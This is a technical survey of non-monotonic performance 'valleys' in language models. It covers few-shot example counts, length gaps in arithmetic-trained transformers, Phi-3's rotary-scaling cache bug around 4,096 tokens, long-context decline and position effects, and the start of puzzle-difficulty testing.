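Xie and colleagues, who reproduced early ascent on artificial data in 2022, suggested instead that examples give the prompt an unfamiliar format, which distracts the model at first. This fits LAMBADA well, since the format changed there between no example and one. It fits the banana question less well, because GPT-3.5 gave a sensible answer to a different task, which confusion about the format alone wouldn't predict. The LAMBADA accuracies don't distinguish between the two explanations. Testing the fill-in-the-blank format with no examples would help, because if accuracy were already low, the first example wouldn't be the cause.

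Lin and Lee acknowledge that their theory covers only linear tasks and prompts with noiseless labels. In further experiments, early ascent still appeared with moderate label noise, with a non-linear function, and with discrete symbols. They designed the training data and prompts to produce it, so these experiments show that early ascent can happen outside the linear case but not how often it happens with ordinary prompts.

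The misleading task can also come from earlier in the same prompt. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions, then gave them prompts that switched from one kind to the other, with up to 20 examples of each. The more linear examples came first, the worse the predictions for the quadratic function. Adding quadratic examples brought the error back down, but each helped less than the one before. Transformers trained first on linear and then on quadratic functions recovered fastest, and those trained on both in random order handled the switch worst. None had been trained on prompts that switched between the two. Rød and colleagues caution that their numbers don't carry over to large language models, though a long chat that moves from one task to another has the same structure.

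### Few and many examples in newer models

Newer models often do best with no examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found this in most settings with recent strong models, no matter how many examples the researchers tried. The examples mainly helped the models use the right output format.

Examples can do considerable harm to the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out their thinking at length before they answer. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five such models high-quality solutions to problems similar to the one they had to solve. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, one solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16% and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one solution lowered accuracy by 1–5% and three lowered it by 4–8%.

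In some of the errors, the model seems to have retrieved the wrong task. One problem was to choose chairs so that no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides. After seeing an example that ruled out adjacent pairs, the model solved an easier problem in which no two chosen chairs could be adjacent. The examples still helped when GPT-4.1 first turned them into general advice and then solved each problem without seeing them, which raised its AIME accuracy from 34% to 48%. Wang and colleagues tested no more than three examples, so their results could be the left side of a valley or the start of a steady decline.

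Long prompts are another possible cause. In one comparison in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with ones chosen for their similarity to the problem cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The similar examples were also much longer. When the researchers used fewer of them to match the total length of the random examples, accuracy returned to about 68%. This suggests that length caused most of the drop, although using fewer similar examples also gives the model less to copy from.

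The point at which accuracy drops can help to separate these causes. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) tested 11 open models that take both images and text. Some lost accuracy on a familiar task after a single example, though their answers remained well formed. A single example is too short for prompt length to be the problem. Two small SmolVLM models lost almost no accuracy at first, then declined gradually as more of their answers came out malformed.

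*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports the closest thing to an early dip in this recent work. It used 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples. Accuracy generally rose with more examples, but on complex images Qwen2.5-VL 3B did worse with 4 and with 16 examples than with none. The researchers suggest that long prompts could be responsible, since 16 or 32 examples can take up more than 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads), but this is a less convincing explanation for the drop at 4. Two separate drops in one small model could also be noise.

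A few examples don't always hurt, either. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) includes a task on which GPT-4o scored 89.1% with a few examples and 5.5% without any. The effect of many examples also depends on the task. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), models without special reasoning training kept improving at classification as the number of examples grew. On reasoning tasks, where the examples included worked steps, their accuracy was unstable and often fell.

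### Where a grid of examples should start and end

A test grid can miss a valley by starting too late as well as by ending too early. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) tested 12 models on prompts filled with 1,000 to 128,000 tokens of examples. Classification improved with longer prompts, at least up to a point. In four of the five classification datasets, the examples are so short that 1,000 tokens hold roughly 40 to 60 of them, so the tests would have missed a dip at one, four or even twenty examples.

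The best number of examples can also be very large. *AdapShot* (2026) tested prompts with 0 to 1,024 examples and found that performance went both up and down over that range. Qwen2.5-7B performed best on most tasks with 256 to 512 examples, while Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one grammar task stayed between 50% and 60% throughout.

Testing 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 examples takes only twelve points. This grid includes the four-example prompt, where GPT-4 wavered between two rules, and goes far beyond the 32 examples where the random-label study stopped. The prompt with no examples should use the same format as the others. Otherwise, a change of format can look like an effect of the first example, as may have happened on LAMBADA.

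## Failures confined to particular input lengths

A model that handles both short and long inputs can still fail at lengths in between, even without a shortcut to abandon or a calculator to switch to. In 2023, researchers trained small models that could multiply 5-digit and 35-digit numbers but not numbers of lengths in between, because the training data contained none. A few lines of code caused another such failure in a Microsoft model. In 2024, users found that its replies turned into gibberish once the text passed 4,096 tokens, although the model was built for prompts many times longer.

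### Multiplication at 5 and 35 digits

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch to do only arithmetic. For multiplication, they used 5,000 examples, each with a first number of up to five digits and a second of up to three. The models learned these products almost perfectly but got none right when the first number had six digits.

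After further training on 1,000 examples with 35-digit numbers, a model could multiply those but could no longer multiply 5-digit ones. The team therefore tried *train-set priming*, their term for mixing a few long examples into the training set from the start. When 50 of the 5,000 examples had a 35-digit first number, accuracy came close to 100% at both 5 and 35 digits. With fewer than 25 such examples, the models never learned to multiply the long numbers.

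The primed models also never learned the lengths from 6 to 34 digits. One that could multiply a 35-digit number by a 3-digit number could not do the same with a 20-digit number. A model primed only on even lengths learned those but failed on odd ones, so it could handle 20 and 22 digits but not 21. With 500 examples spread over all lengths from 6 to 35, accuracy was above 95% at every length.

Examples of one length do seem to help a model learn other lengths a little. A model needed about 10 priming examples to learn 6-digit numbers and about 50 to learn 35-digit ones, with roughly linear growth in between. Learning all thirty lengths separately would therefore take around 900 examples, but 500 were enough to learn them together. However, when a length had no examples of its own, examples of neighbouring lengths didn't help the model learn it.

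### Why this is not a handoff

In the calculator example, choosing better between methods would remove the valley. That wouldn't help the primed models, because nothing suggests they had any working method for 20-digit numbers. Adding training data at the missing lengths fixed their failures.

The odd and even result is especially hard to explain as a handoff from one method to another. A model that moves from a heuristic to a general method as numbers grow should switch once, or at most alternate between them over a limited range of lengths. To produce this pattern, it would have to switch back and forth with every added digit.

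Jelassi and colleagues don't explain why the gaps are so sharp, but the layout of the numbers may contribute. They wrote each number from the left and filled the remaining places with blanks, so the last digit of a 20-digit number and the last digit of a 21-digit number were in different places. A model might have to learn separately where numbers of each length end. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) reports a related weakness in models trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits. When these models made mistakes on 11-digit numbers, they often added neighbouring digits instead of the correct ones.

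Large language models are less likely to have such gaps when the length in question is that of the whole text. They learn by predicting each next token, so a long document also gives them practice at every shorter length. That doesn't help with the length of something inside the text, such as a number. Jelassi and colleagues point out that numbers with 15 or more digits hardly ever appear in print, and the ones that do could cluster at particular lengths, such as the 16 digits of many payment cards. Whether this creates gaps in a large model is an open question.

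A tester could misjudge either primed model. The model primed on even lengths would pass at 10, 20 and 30 digits, which are all even. The model primed on 35 digits would fail at 10 and 20. That looks like an ordinary limit somewhere above 5 digits, so few people would go on to try 35.

### Two training runs can differ

Jelassi and colleagues averaged their results over three training runs. Their averages at 5 and 35 digits were close to 100%, which would be impossible if any run had failed, so these successes weren't the luck of a single run. Other results on input length depend much more on luck.

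Zhou and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 100 digits. The best run got more than 98% of the 100-digit sums right. Ten runs used the same examples in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All ten reached a training error close to zero and were perfect on the training lengths, but their accuracy beyond 40 digits varied widely. Changing the order of the examples while keeping the starting weights also made a large difference, and accuracy on long sums rose and fell during a single run.

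These models were trained on every length up to 40, so they varied in how far beyond that range they worked, not in gaps within it. Still, a developer who retrains a model can't assume it will fail at the same lengths as before, and can't detect any change from the training error.

### How Phi-3 keeps track of position

Microsoft's Phi-3-mini is a model with 3.8 billion parameters that anyone can download. One version, Phi-3-mini-128k, accepts about 128,000 tokens, but its replies broke down at 4,096. The explanation involves how the model represents the order of tokens.

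When a transformer processes a token, it compares a list of numbers for that token (the query) with a list for each earlier token (the key), and the results determine how much each earlier token matters. Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, brings position into this comparison. It treats the numbers in each list as pairs, pictures each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle that grows with the token's position. For a token at position m, the angle of pair i is m · θᵢ, with

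θᵢ = 10,000^(−2i/d),

where d is the length of the list. If the query is at position m and the key at position n, the comparison depends on the difference between their angles, (m − n) · θᵢ. Only the distance between the two tokens matters, not where in the text they are.

Some pairs turn much faster than others. *LongRoPE2* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Phi-3-mini, one of the faster pairs completes a turn every 24 tokens, while the slowest needs 51,861. A text of 4,096 tokens takes the slowest pair through only about 8% of a turn. In a much longer text, that pair reaches angles that never occurred in training, and the model's predictions can become as bad as an untrained model's.

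The usual remedy is to slow the rotation by giving each pair a scaling factor λᵢ, so that its angle becomes m · θᵢ / λᵢ. The slow pairs need a factor of at least 32 to fit 131,072 tokens (128k) into the range of angles that 4,096 tokens cover. *LongRoPE* (Ding et al., 2024) presents a method that searches for a good factor for each pair, and lists the 128k versions of Phi-3 among the method's uses.

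Large factors also squeeze the angles of neighbouring tokens together, which makes short texts harder to process. When Shang and colleagues extended Phi-3-mini to 128k with three existing methods, its score on the MMLU exam fell by 3.5 to 7.6 points. LongRoPE therefore readjusts the factors for shorter texts, so Phi-3-mini-128k came with two sets, a short set for texts of up to 4,096 tokens and a long set for longer texts.

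### What happens when a reply crosses 4,096 tokens

At every step, the code checked how long the text was so far. It used the long set of factors above 4,096 tokens and the short set otherwise. The lines of code that J22 posted in *Continue the discussion*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, show this check.

That would be harmless if the model recomputed everything at every step. Because doing so would be very slow, the software caches the already rotated keys of all earlier tokens.

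If a prompt has 4,000 tokens and the reply will have 500, the model processes the prompt and the first 96 reply tokens with the short factors and stores their keys. When it processes the 97th reply token, the text is 4,097 tokens long and the code switches to the long factors. The model then compares this token's query, which has a long-factor angle, with 4,096 stored keys that have short-factor angles.

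The difference between the angles is then

m · θᵢ / λ(long) − n · θᵢ / λ(short),

which no longer depends only on the distance m − n. Take a slow pair, with invented factors of 1 in the short set and 32 in the long one, and compare the token at position 4,097 with the one at position 4,000. The true distance is 97. With the short factors throughout, the difference would be 97θ, and with the long factors throughout, about 3θ. Either would make sense to the model. With the mixture it is (4,097/32 − 4,000)θ, or about −3,872θ, as if the earlier token came thousands of positions *after* the current one. This never happens in training, where a token is only ever compared with itself and earlier tokens. Meanwhile, the token at position 128 appears to be in the same place as the current one.

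A smaller difference between the two sets can also cause problems, because the factors apply to the whole position number. With factors of 1 and 1.05, the same calculation gives about −98, so a token 97 positions back appears to be 98 positions ahead.

This fits what users reported in July 2024 in einsteiner1983's Hugging Face thread, *When input tokens &lt; 4096 but total input+output tokens &gt;4096 the model produces poor output*. One wrote that if a prompt was slightly below 4,096 tokens and the reply crossed that number, "the entire generation afterward is completely gibberish". Someone from Nvidia first suspected the company's own software, but then saw the same problem with the standard version. Another user removed the short factors from the code and no longer got incoherent text on either side of 4,096.

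In *clarification on the usage of `short_factor` and `long_factor`?*, J22 had already tested the two sets of factors. The long factors worked on short texts, though less well than the short ones, but mixing the two sets did not work. The failure is therefore a case of interference, but here the methods are two ways of encoding position, and the code rather than the model chooses between them. A Microsoft employee replied that the boundary around 4,096 was a "point of pain", but thought that keeping the short factors when a text turned out to be long would be less reliable than switching.

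According to J22, the first version of the code probably never used the long factors. The switch came from a fix that gugarosa made on 24 April 2024, *fix(modeling_phi3): Fixes inv_freq not being re-computed for extended RoPE*, which brought those factors into use.

### Which prompts fail

Let P be the number of tokens in the prompt and R the number in the reply. The model starts with the short factors if P is at most 4,096, and the text crosses the boundary if P + R is more than 4,096. Both conditions hold when

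4,097 − R ≤ P ≤ 4,096.

With a reply of 500 tokens, that means prompts of 3,597 to 4,096 tokens. Shorter prompts never reach the switch. Longer ones use the long factors from the beginning, so their queries and keys match. (At the very bottom of the band, a prompt of 3,597 tokens just escapes, because the model chooses the 4,097th token before it switches.)

The band of affected prompt lengths is as wide as the reply is long. A reply of 2,000 tokens puts every prompt from 2,097 to 4,096 tokens at risk, while a one-word answer puts almost none at risk. A multiple-choice test that asks only for a letter would therefore miss the problem, whatever prompt lengths it covered.

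Within the band, more of the reply goes wrong as the prompt gets longer. With a 3,600-token prompt, only the last few words of a 500-token reply go wrong, but with a 4,090-token prompt, almost the whole reply does. The effect on the score depends on where the answer appears in the reply. If the model answers first and then explains, it would still get many prompts in the band right. If it reasons first and answers at the end, it would get nearly all of them wrong. On a test that mixes both kinds of question, accuracy should fall gradually from about 3,600 tokens and jump back up at 4,097.

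These figures come from the code. The evidence for the failure is users' reports, but nobody in the threads measured accuracy at each input length, so the slope is a prediction.

### Which test grids hit the band

Long-context tests often use round lengths such as 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, or powers of two such as 4,096 and 8,192. What the tester counts as length determines whether such a grid reveals the Phi-3 failure. The table again assumes a 500-token reply.

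| Nominal length | What it counts | Prompt | Prompt plus reply | In the band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Prompt only | 4,000 | 4,500 | Yes |
| 4,096 | Prompt only | 4,096 | 4,596 | Yes |
| 8,000 | Prompt only | 8,000 | 8,500 | No |
| 4,000 | Prompt and reply | 3,500 | 4,000 | No |
| 4,096 | Prompt and reply | 3,596 | 4,096 | No |
| 8,000 | Prompt and reply | 7,500 | 8,000 | No |

If the length includes the room left for the reply, the failing lengths run from 4,097 to 4,596 tokens. A test at 4,096 misses this band by one token, and no grid of round thousands or powers of two includes a length inside it. The same grids do hit the band when the length counts only the prompt, but only because the limit is a power of two close to a round thousand. Prompts of 3,000 and 5,000 tokens would miss it. A tester can be sure of hitting it by spacing the prompts at most 500 tokens apart.

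People who chat with the model can't choose lengths this way, and any conversation that goes on long enough will pass 4,096 tokens. If this happens during the user's message, the software can process the whole conversation with the long factors without error, but if it happens during the model's reply, the rest of that reply is lost.

Failures can also depend on which prompts are processed together. Servers often handle several requests in a batch, and the code chose between the short and long factors based on the longest text in the batch, so a short prompt could get the long factors if another prompt was long. Microsoft told J22 that it did not currently support batches of mixed lengths. In 2025, a Hugging Face user called raghavgg reported that Phi-4-mini, a later Microsoft model, produced garbage when it handled several long prompts in parallel, but behaved differently when it handled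 them one at a time. Microsoft suggested overwriting the short factors with the long ones, which worked. The thread doesn't establish the cause, but a test that sends one prompt at a time would have missed this failure at every length.

### Fixes and what they cost

Microsoft told users in the 2024 thread that the code released with the next version, Phi-3.5, dealt with the problem, and that a repair to Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running models, was under way. On 26 September, haipingwu (2024) added a repair of this kind, *fix_rope_scaling*, to the version of Phi-3.5 that also takes images. When the text first passes the switching point, the software discards the stored keys and values and recomputes them with the long factors. In a code comment, haipingwu acknowledges that this one token will take longer, but calls that "better than current failure". The repair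 lets the model keep the short factors for short texts, where they work better.

vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, avoids the switch altogether. If the operator allows texts of more than 4,096 tokens, vLLM uses the long factors for every request, including the short ones, and prints a warning that shorter texts will suffer somewhat. This trades a severe failure in a narrow band for a small loss across all short prompts. It also means that the same model can do better or worse on a 1,000-token prompt depending on a setting that has nothing to do with that prompt.

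llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, took a similar route early on. In llama.cpp's *llama : add phi3 128K model support*, the choice of factors depends only on the context size that the user sets in advance. A user in the 2024 thread ran the same prompt in llama.cpp and saw no gibberish, at least in a short test. So two people who tested the same model in the same month could have come to opposite conclusions, simply because they ran it with different software.

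Some software still changes the factors with length. A copy of Transformers code in *modeling rope utils*, stored in July 2026, chooses the set by the current length of the text, which is safe if the cache is recomputed when the set changes. Modular's *LongRoPERotaryEmbedding* for Phi-3.5 describes using short factors for positions up to the limit and long factors beyond it. By the calculation above, this would mix the two sets in every text that passes the limit, even if the prompt is already long, so anyone who relies on it should test well beyond 4,096 tokens.

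The conflict also occurs outside Microsoft's models. A user who posted *Issue with DynamicYaRN and Key-Value Cache Reuse in vLLM* ran into it with another scaling method that adjusts to text length. *Jet-Long* (2026), a newer method of this kind, keeps the stored keys in their original coordinates even as the scaling changes. LongRoPE2 retains more of a model's ability on short texts than the older methods, but it too uses one encoding for short inputs and another for long ones. Software that runs such a model has to handle replies that cross the limit partway through.

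## Long inputs: steady decline, and weak spots in the middle

Phi-3's failure just past 4,096 tokens came from faulty software. Models without such a fault also do worse on long inputs, but most of them keep getting less accurate as the input grows and don't recover, so their decline isn't a valley. The clearest valley in long inputs appears when the position of the relevant text changes, rather than the length of the input.

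### The same question with more text around it

Longer documents often come with harder questions, so a fair test of length has to keep the question the same. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) did this by padding each of 300 true-or-false problems to lengths between 250 and 3,000 tokens. In one problem, the model reads that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, and must judge whether Samantha is younger than Julian.

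Average accuracy across five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, fell from 92% to 68% as padding made the inputs longer. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also fell when the padding was only copies of the relevant paragraphs, so trouble finding those paragraphs can't explain the whole decline. The models answered "false" more often as the inputs grew, so a test where most correct answers were "false" would have understated the decline.

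In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) also checked whether the models could still find the facts. They put the facts first, then filler, then the question. With 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU exam problems word for word, yet its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%.

The team then replaced the filler with blank spaces, and finally masked it, which stops the model from attending to it at all. A masked prompt amounts to the original short problem with a longer distance between the facts and the question. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, in per cent, still fell:

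| Task | No filler | 3,750 masked tokens | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 | 86.0 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 47.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 81.8 | 66.5 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.8 | 51.5 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 41.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3 | 51.8 | 35.3 | 40.8 | 7.3 |

On three of the tasks, accuracy was slightly lower at 7,500 tokens than at 15,000, but it was lowest at 30,000, so the overall trend was still a decline.

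Extra tokens lower accuracy even when they are blank and don't separate the facts from the question. When the researchers put the blanks before the facts, so that the facts stayed next to the question, accuracy at 30,000 tokens fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral-7B.

Larger commercial models lost less accuracy, and one of their curves looks like a valley. Gemini 2.0 solved 86.0% of the HumanEval problems without filler, 75.0% with 7,500 blanks, 83.5% with 15,000 and 84.2% with 30,000. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the model solved 18 fewer with 7,500 blanks than with none, then 14 more with 15,000 than with 7,500. That is a lot for chance alone, but it is the deepest such dip among twelve curves (three models on four tasks), and GPT-4o's score on the same problems did not drop with 7,500 blanks. The figures for Claude are less reliable because the paper prints identical rows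 for two different tasks.

### Why there is usually no recovery

A model that simply reads a longer prompt has no second method that could take over at the far end. Du and colleagues supplied one. They had the model first recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem from its own short recitation. On GSM8K with essays as filler, this roughly halted Mistral-7B's decline:

| Filler tokens | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
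|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 70.6 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 35.5 |
| Recite, then answer | 76.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 |

Reciting takes time, so suppose a developer turned it on only for prompts with at least 15,000 tokens of filler. Accuracy would then be 70.6% with no filler, 43.4% at 7,500 tokens and 69.1% at 15,000, a valley of about 26 points. Turning on reciting at a shorter filler length would remove the valley, just as switching to the calculator earlier would in the multiplication example.

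More reasoning helps newer models with long inputs but doesn't stop the decline. In *CL-bench* (2026), where models must learn new material from the prompt, high and low reasoning effort often gave similar results up to 4,000 tokens, and high effort helped more at greater lengths. Every model still did worse as the material got longer, at both effort levels.

### An unexplained dip at 4,096 tokens

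The best evidence for a valley as total prompt length increases comes from a fact-checking study. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues asked five open models whether a piece of evidence supported or refuted a claim. They placed the evidence at 11 positions in prompts of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, and filled the rest with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. Accuracy generally fell with length, but Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B reached a low at 4,096 tokens and partly recovered at 8,192.

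On FEVEROUS, a set of 4,000 claims, half of them true, the dip is too large to be ordinary sampling noise. With the evidence in the middle of the prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 55% at 4,096 tokens, barely better than guessing, and 69% at 16,384. Qwen3-32B scored lowest at 4,096 tokens for all 11 evidence positions, 4 to 11 points below its score at its best length.

The filler could have caused the dip. Every claim came with the same article, so testing thousands of claims doesn't average out a quirk in that text or in where it was cut off. However, Qwen2.5-7B often did *best* at 4,096 tokens, so the filler at that length can't be bad for every model. The researchers suggest that the cause could be how the models distribute attention or the lengths they trained on, but they tested neither idea. The results give no evidence that the models change method. Repeating the test with other fillers, and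 at lengths such as 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, would show whether the dip is real and how wide it is.

Qwen3-8B's dip also depended on position. When the evidence came at the very start, the model scored 79% or 80% at every length.

### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) made this dependence on position widely known in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models 2,655 real search questions, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that passage came first or last and lower when it was in between, so plotting accuracy against position gave a U-shaped curve.

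GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the right passage and 56.1% when it received none and had to answer from memory. When it received 20 or 30 passages with the right one in the worst position, it scored lower than it did from memory.

This valley can arise without a switch between methods. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, trained small language models from scratch on two memory tasks and reproduced the U shape. One task required recall from anywhere in the input and led the models to favour the beginning, partly because transformers process text from left to right and give the first tokens a lot of attention. The other task mostly required the latest items and led the models to favour the end. If large models work the same way, the middle is weak because it benefits from neither preference.

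Later studies disagreed about whether the effect exists. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), Veseli, Chibane and colleagues noted that the studies that found it used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while one that didn't used about 100,000. They therefore measured input length as a share of the context window, the longest text a model accepts. They tested six open models, with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, at seven lengths from 6% to 100% of each model's window, and put the relevant text at the start, middle or end.

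The U shape was strongest when the input filled no more than half the window. Beyond that, accuracy for text at the start dropped to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy for text at the end held up. In a full window, Llama-3-70B did best with text at the end and worst with text at the start. *HELMET* (2024) had already found that, in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models often recalled a fact from the middle better than one from the start.

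Veseli and colleagues' results may also show a valley over length. Models answered reasoning questions about text in the middle or at the end more accurately when the window was full than when it was half or three-quarters full. With 400 true-or-false questions for each combination of model, position and length, a difference of a few points could be noise.

### How one position or one length misleads

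The table shows invented accuracies, in per cent, for a model with an 8,000-token window that behaves as Veseli and colleagues describe.

| Input length | Fact at start | Fact in middle | Fact at end | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 95 | 75 | 95 | 88 |
| 4,000 | 85 | 70 | 93 | 83 |
| 8,000 | 60 | 68 | 92 | 73 |

As inputs get longer, accuracy drops by only 3 points if the fact is always at the end, but by 35 if it is always at the start. A tester who varies the fact's position only at 2,000 tokens finds a deep valley in accuracy, but one who does so only at 8,000 finds none, because at that length accuracy rises steadily as the fact moves towards the end.

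Veseli and colleagues measure the effect by adding how far the middle falls below the start to how far it falls below the end. They count it as zero unless the middle is worse than both. In this table, the effect is 20 + 20 = 40 points at 2,000 tokens, 15 + 23 = 38 at 4,000, and zero at 8,000. It drops to zero because the start has become worse than the middle, not because performance has improved.

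Changing length and position together can produce a false valley. Suppose the fact is at the start of the 2,000-token input, in the middle of the 4,000-token one and at the end of the 8,000-token one. The scores are then 95, 70 and 92, which looks like a valley over length even though accuracy falls with length at every position. A test that draws one random position for each length can produce this pattern by chance.

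### Needle charts and doubling lengths

The best-known test of long inputs is Greg Kamradt's needle-in-a-haystack test from 2023. It hides one sentence (the needle) in a long stretch of essays (the haystack), and the model has to answer a question using that sentence. The test varies the length of the text and the depth of the needle, and results are charted by both, so the chart can reveal a weak middle as well as a weak length. But the question usually shares words with the needle, which makes the needle easy to find, so even a perfect chart reveals little about harder tasks.

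Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) used harder tasks and more widely spaced input lengths in *RULER*. Its 13 tasks include finding several needles, following a chain of variables and picking out the most common words in a list. The team tested 17 models with 500 examples per task at 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Almost all the models got much worse as the inputs grew, although they did nearly perfectly on the simple needle test.

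Doubling the input length at each step covers a wide range with few tests, but half of all lengths up to 128,000 tokens lie between the last two points, 64,000 and 128,000. RULER scores for Llama 3.1 70B, which *Jamba-1.5* (2024) reproduces, fall from 96.5 at 4,000 tokens to 88.4 at 64,000, then to 66.6 at 128,000. These scores don't show whether performance between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens declines gradually, drops suddenly, or dips and recovers.

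RULER's summary figure can hide a dip even at a tested length. This figure, a model's "effective length", is the longest tested length at which the model beats a fixed threshold, the score of the older Llama-2-7B at 4,000 tokens. By that definition, a model that fell below the threshold at 16,000 tokens and rose above it again at 32,000 would have an effective length of at least 32,000.

Some current RULER users test even fewer lengths. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) ran it at only 4,096, 16,384 and 32,768 tokens. If Bernardelle and colleagues had also started at 4,096 and skipped 8,192, they would have missed the left side of Qwen3-8B's dip, and its accuracy with evidence in the middle would have seemed to improve with length.

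Other recent tests also sample only a few input lengths. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), models had to identify a player's strategy from 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 rounds of play. Accuracy tended to fall as the number of rounds increased in all seven model configurations, even though more rounds provide more evidence. The researchers fitted a straight line to each configuration's four points, which can show an overall decline but can't show accuracy dipping and then recovering.

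### Uneven curves in Chroma's tests

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found that all 18 models it tested, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse as inputs grew, which agrees with the academic work. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs are unreliable, because it sells software that retrieves relevant text so that models don't have to read everything, but it published its code. The needle tests covered eight lengths, more than most studies, and 11 positions. Position made no notable difference.

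The models found the needle more often when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order than when the text made sense. So the shape of a length curve can depend on the filler text, as it may have with the llama article.

In Chroma's test with the most closely spaced lengths, models had to copy a list of one repeated word with a single different word in it, at 12 lengths from 25 to 10,000 words. GPT-4 Turbo did better at about 500 words than at slightly shorter or longer lengths. Between 50 and 250 words it tended to keep repeating the word until it reached its output limit, and beyond 500 it tended to stop too early. A model that shifts from writing too much to writing too little can get the length about right in between, which produces a peak instead of a valley.

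In this copying test, the required answer grows with the input, so the task itself changes with length. Chroma also left out replies in which a model didn't attempt the task. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, such replies typically began at around 2,500 words. They were rare (under 3% for each model), but if they fell mostly within one band of lengths, a curve that leaves them out would not show it.

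### What rotary encoding predicts

Part of the decline may come from rotary position encoding, which rotates some pairs of numbers faster than others. *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) proves that this encoding becomes unreliable as texts grow. A nearby token eventually becomes no more likely to get attention than a much more distant one, and a token that gets more attention than another at one position may get less at another position. In both cases, the probability of failure approaches one half.

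Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, examined the second failure more closely. Let D(m) be the attention score of a relevant token minus that of an irrelevant one, when either is m tokens back. The model favours the relevant token as long as D(m) is positive. Each pair of numbers contributes a wave to D. In an invented case, the slow pairs contribute a constant 1 and a single fast pair completes a turn every 24 tokens:

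D(m) = 1 + 1.5 · cos(15° · m).

The difference is 2.5 at distance 0, −0.5 at 12, and 2.5 again at 24. It is negative from 9 to 15 tokens, from 33 to 39, and so on. The comparison therefore fails in narrow bands and recovers after each one, even though the method doesn't change. A real model adds up many waves in many attention heads, so averaging over many questions would probably blur these bands into a gradual decline.

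Weakening the fast pair would prevent these reversals, but it would also make neighbouring positions harder to tell apart, because the slow pairs barely change from one token to the next. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there is a length beyond which a given comparison must have at least one of these problems. In 49 task settings, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were more prone to reversals on reasoning tasks, and more prone to confusing positions on tasks that required finding one of several similar items.

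Adjusting the fast pairs to suit the task raised accuracy in almost two thirds of the settings, by up to 20 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several adjustments and reported the best result on the same examples.

The theory gives no reason to expect average accuracy to recover at greater lengths, but it suggests that individual questions could fail at some distances and succeed at slightly greater ones. The usual test grids are too coarse to check this. Eleven evenly spaced positions in a 16,384-token prompt are about 1,600 tokens apart, while the bands in the example are seven tokens wide.

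## Problem difficulty: puzzles, arithmetic and constraint problems

Puzzles make it easy to look for a performance valley as difficulty increases, because a tester can enlarge them one step at a time without changing the rules. Language models usually solve the small ones, fail at some larger size, and keep failing beyond it, even when they change methods along the way. Some logic problems are hardest in a middle range, but ordinary solving programs struggle there too, so a dip in that range wouldn't be evidence that a model is switching between methods.

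### Puzzles that grow one step at a time

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

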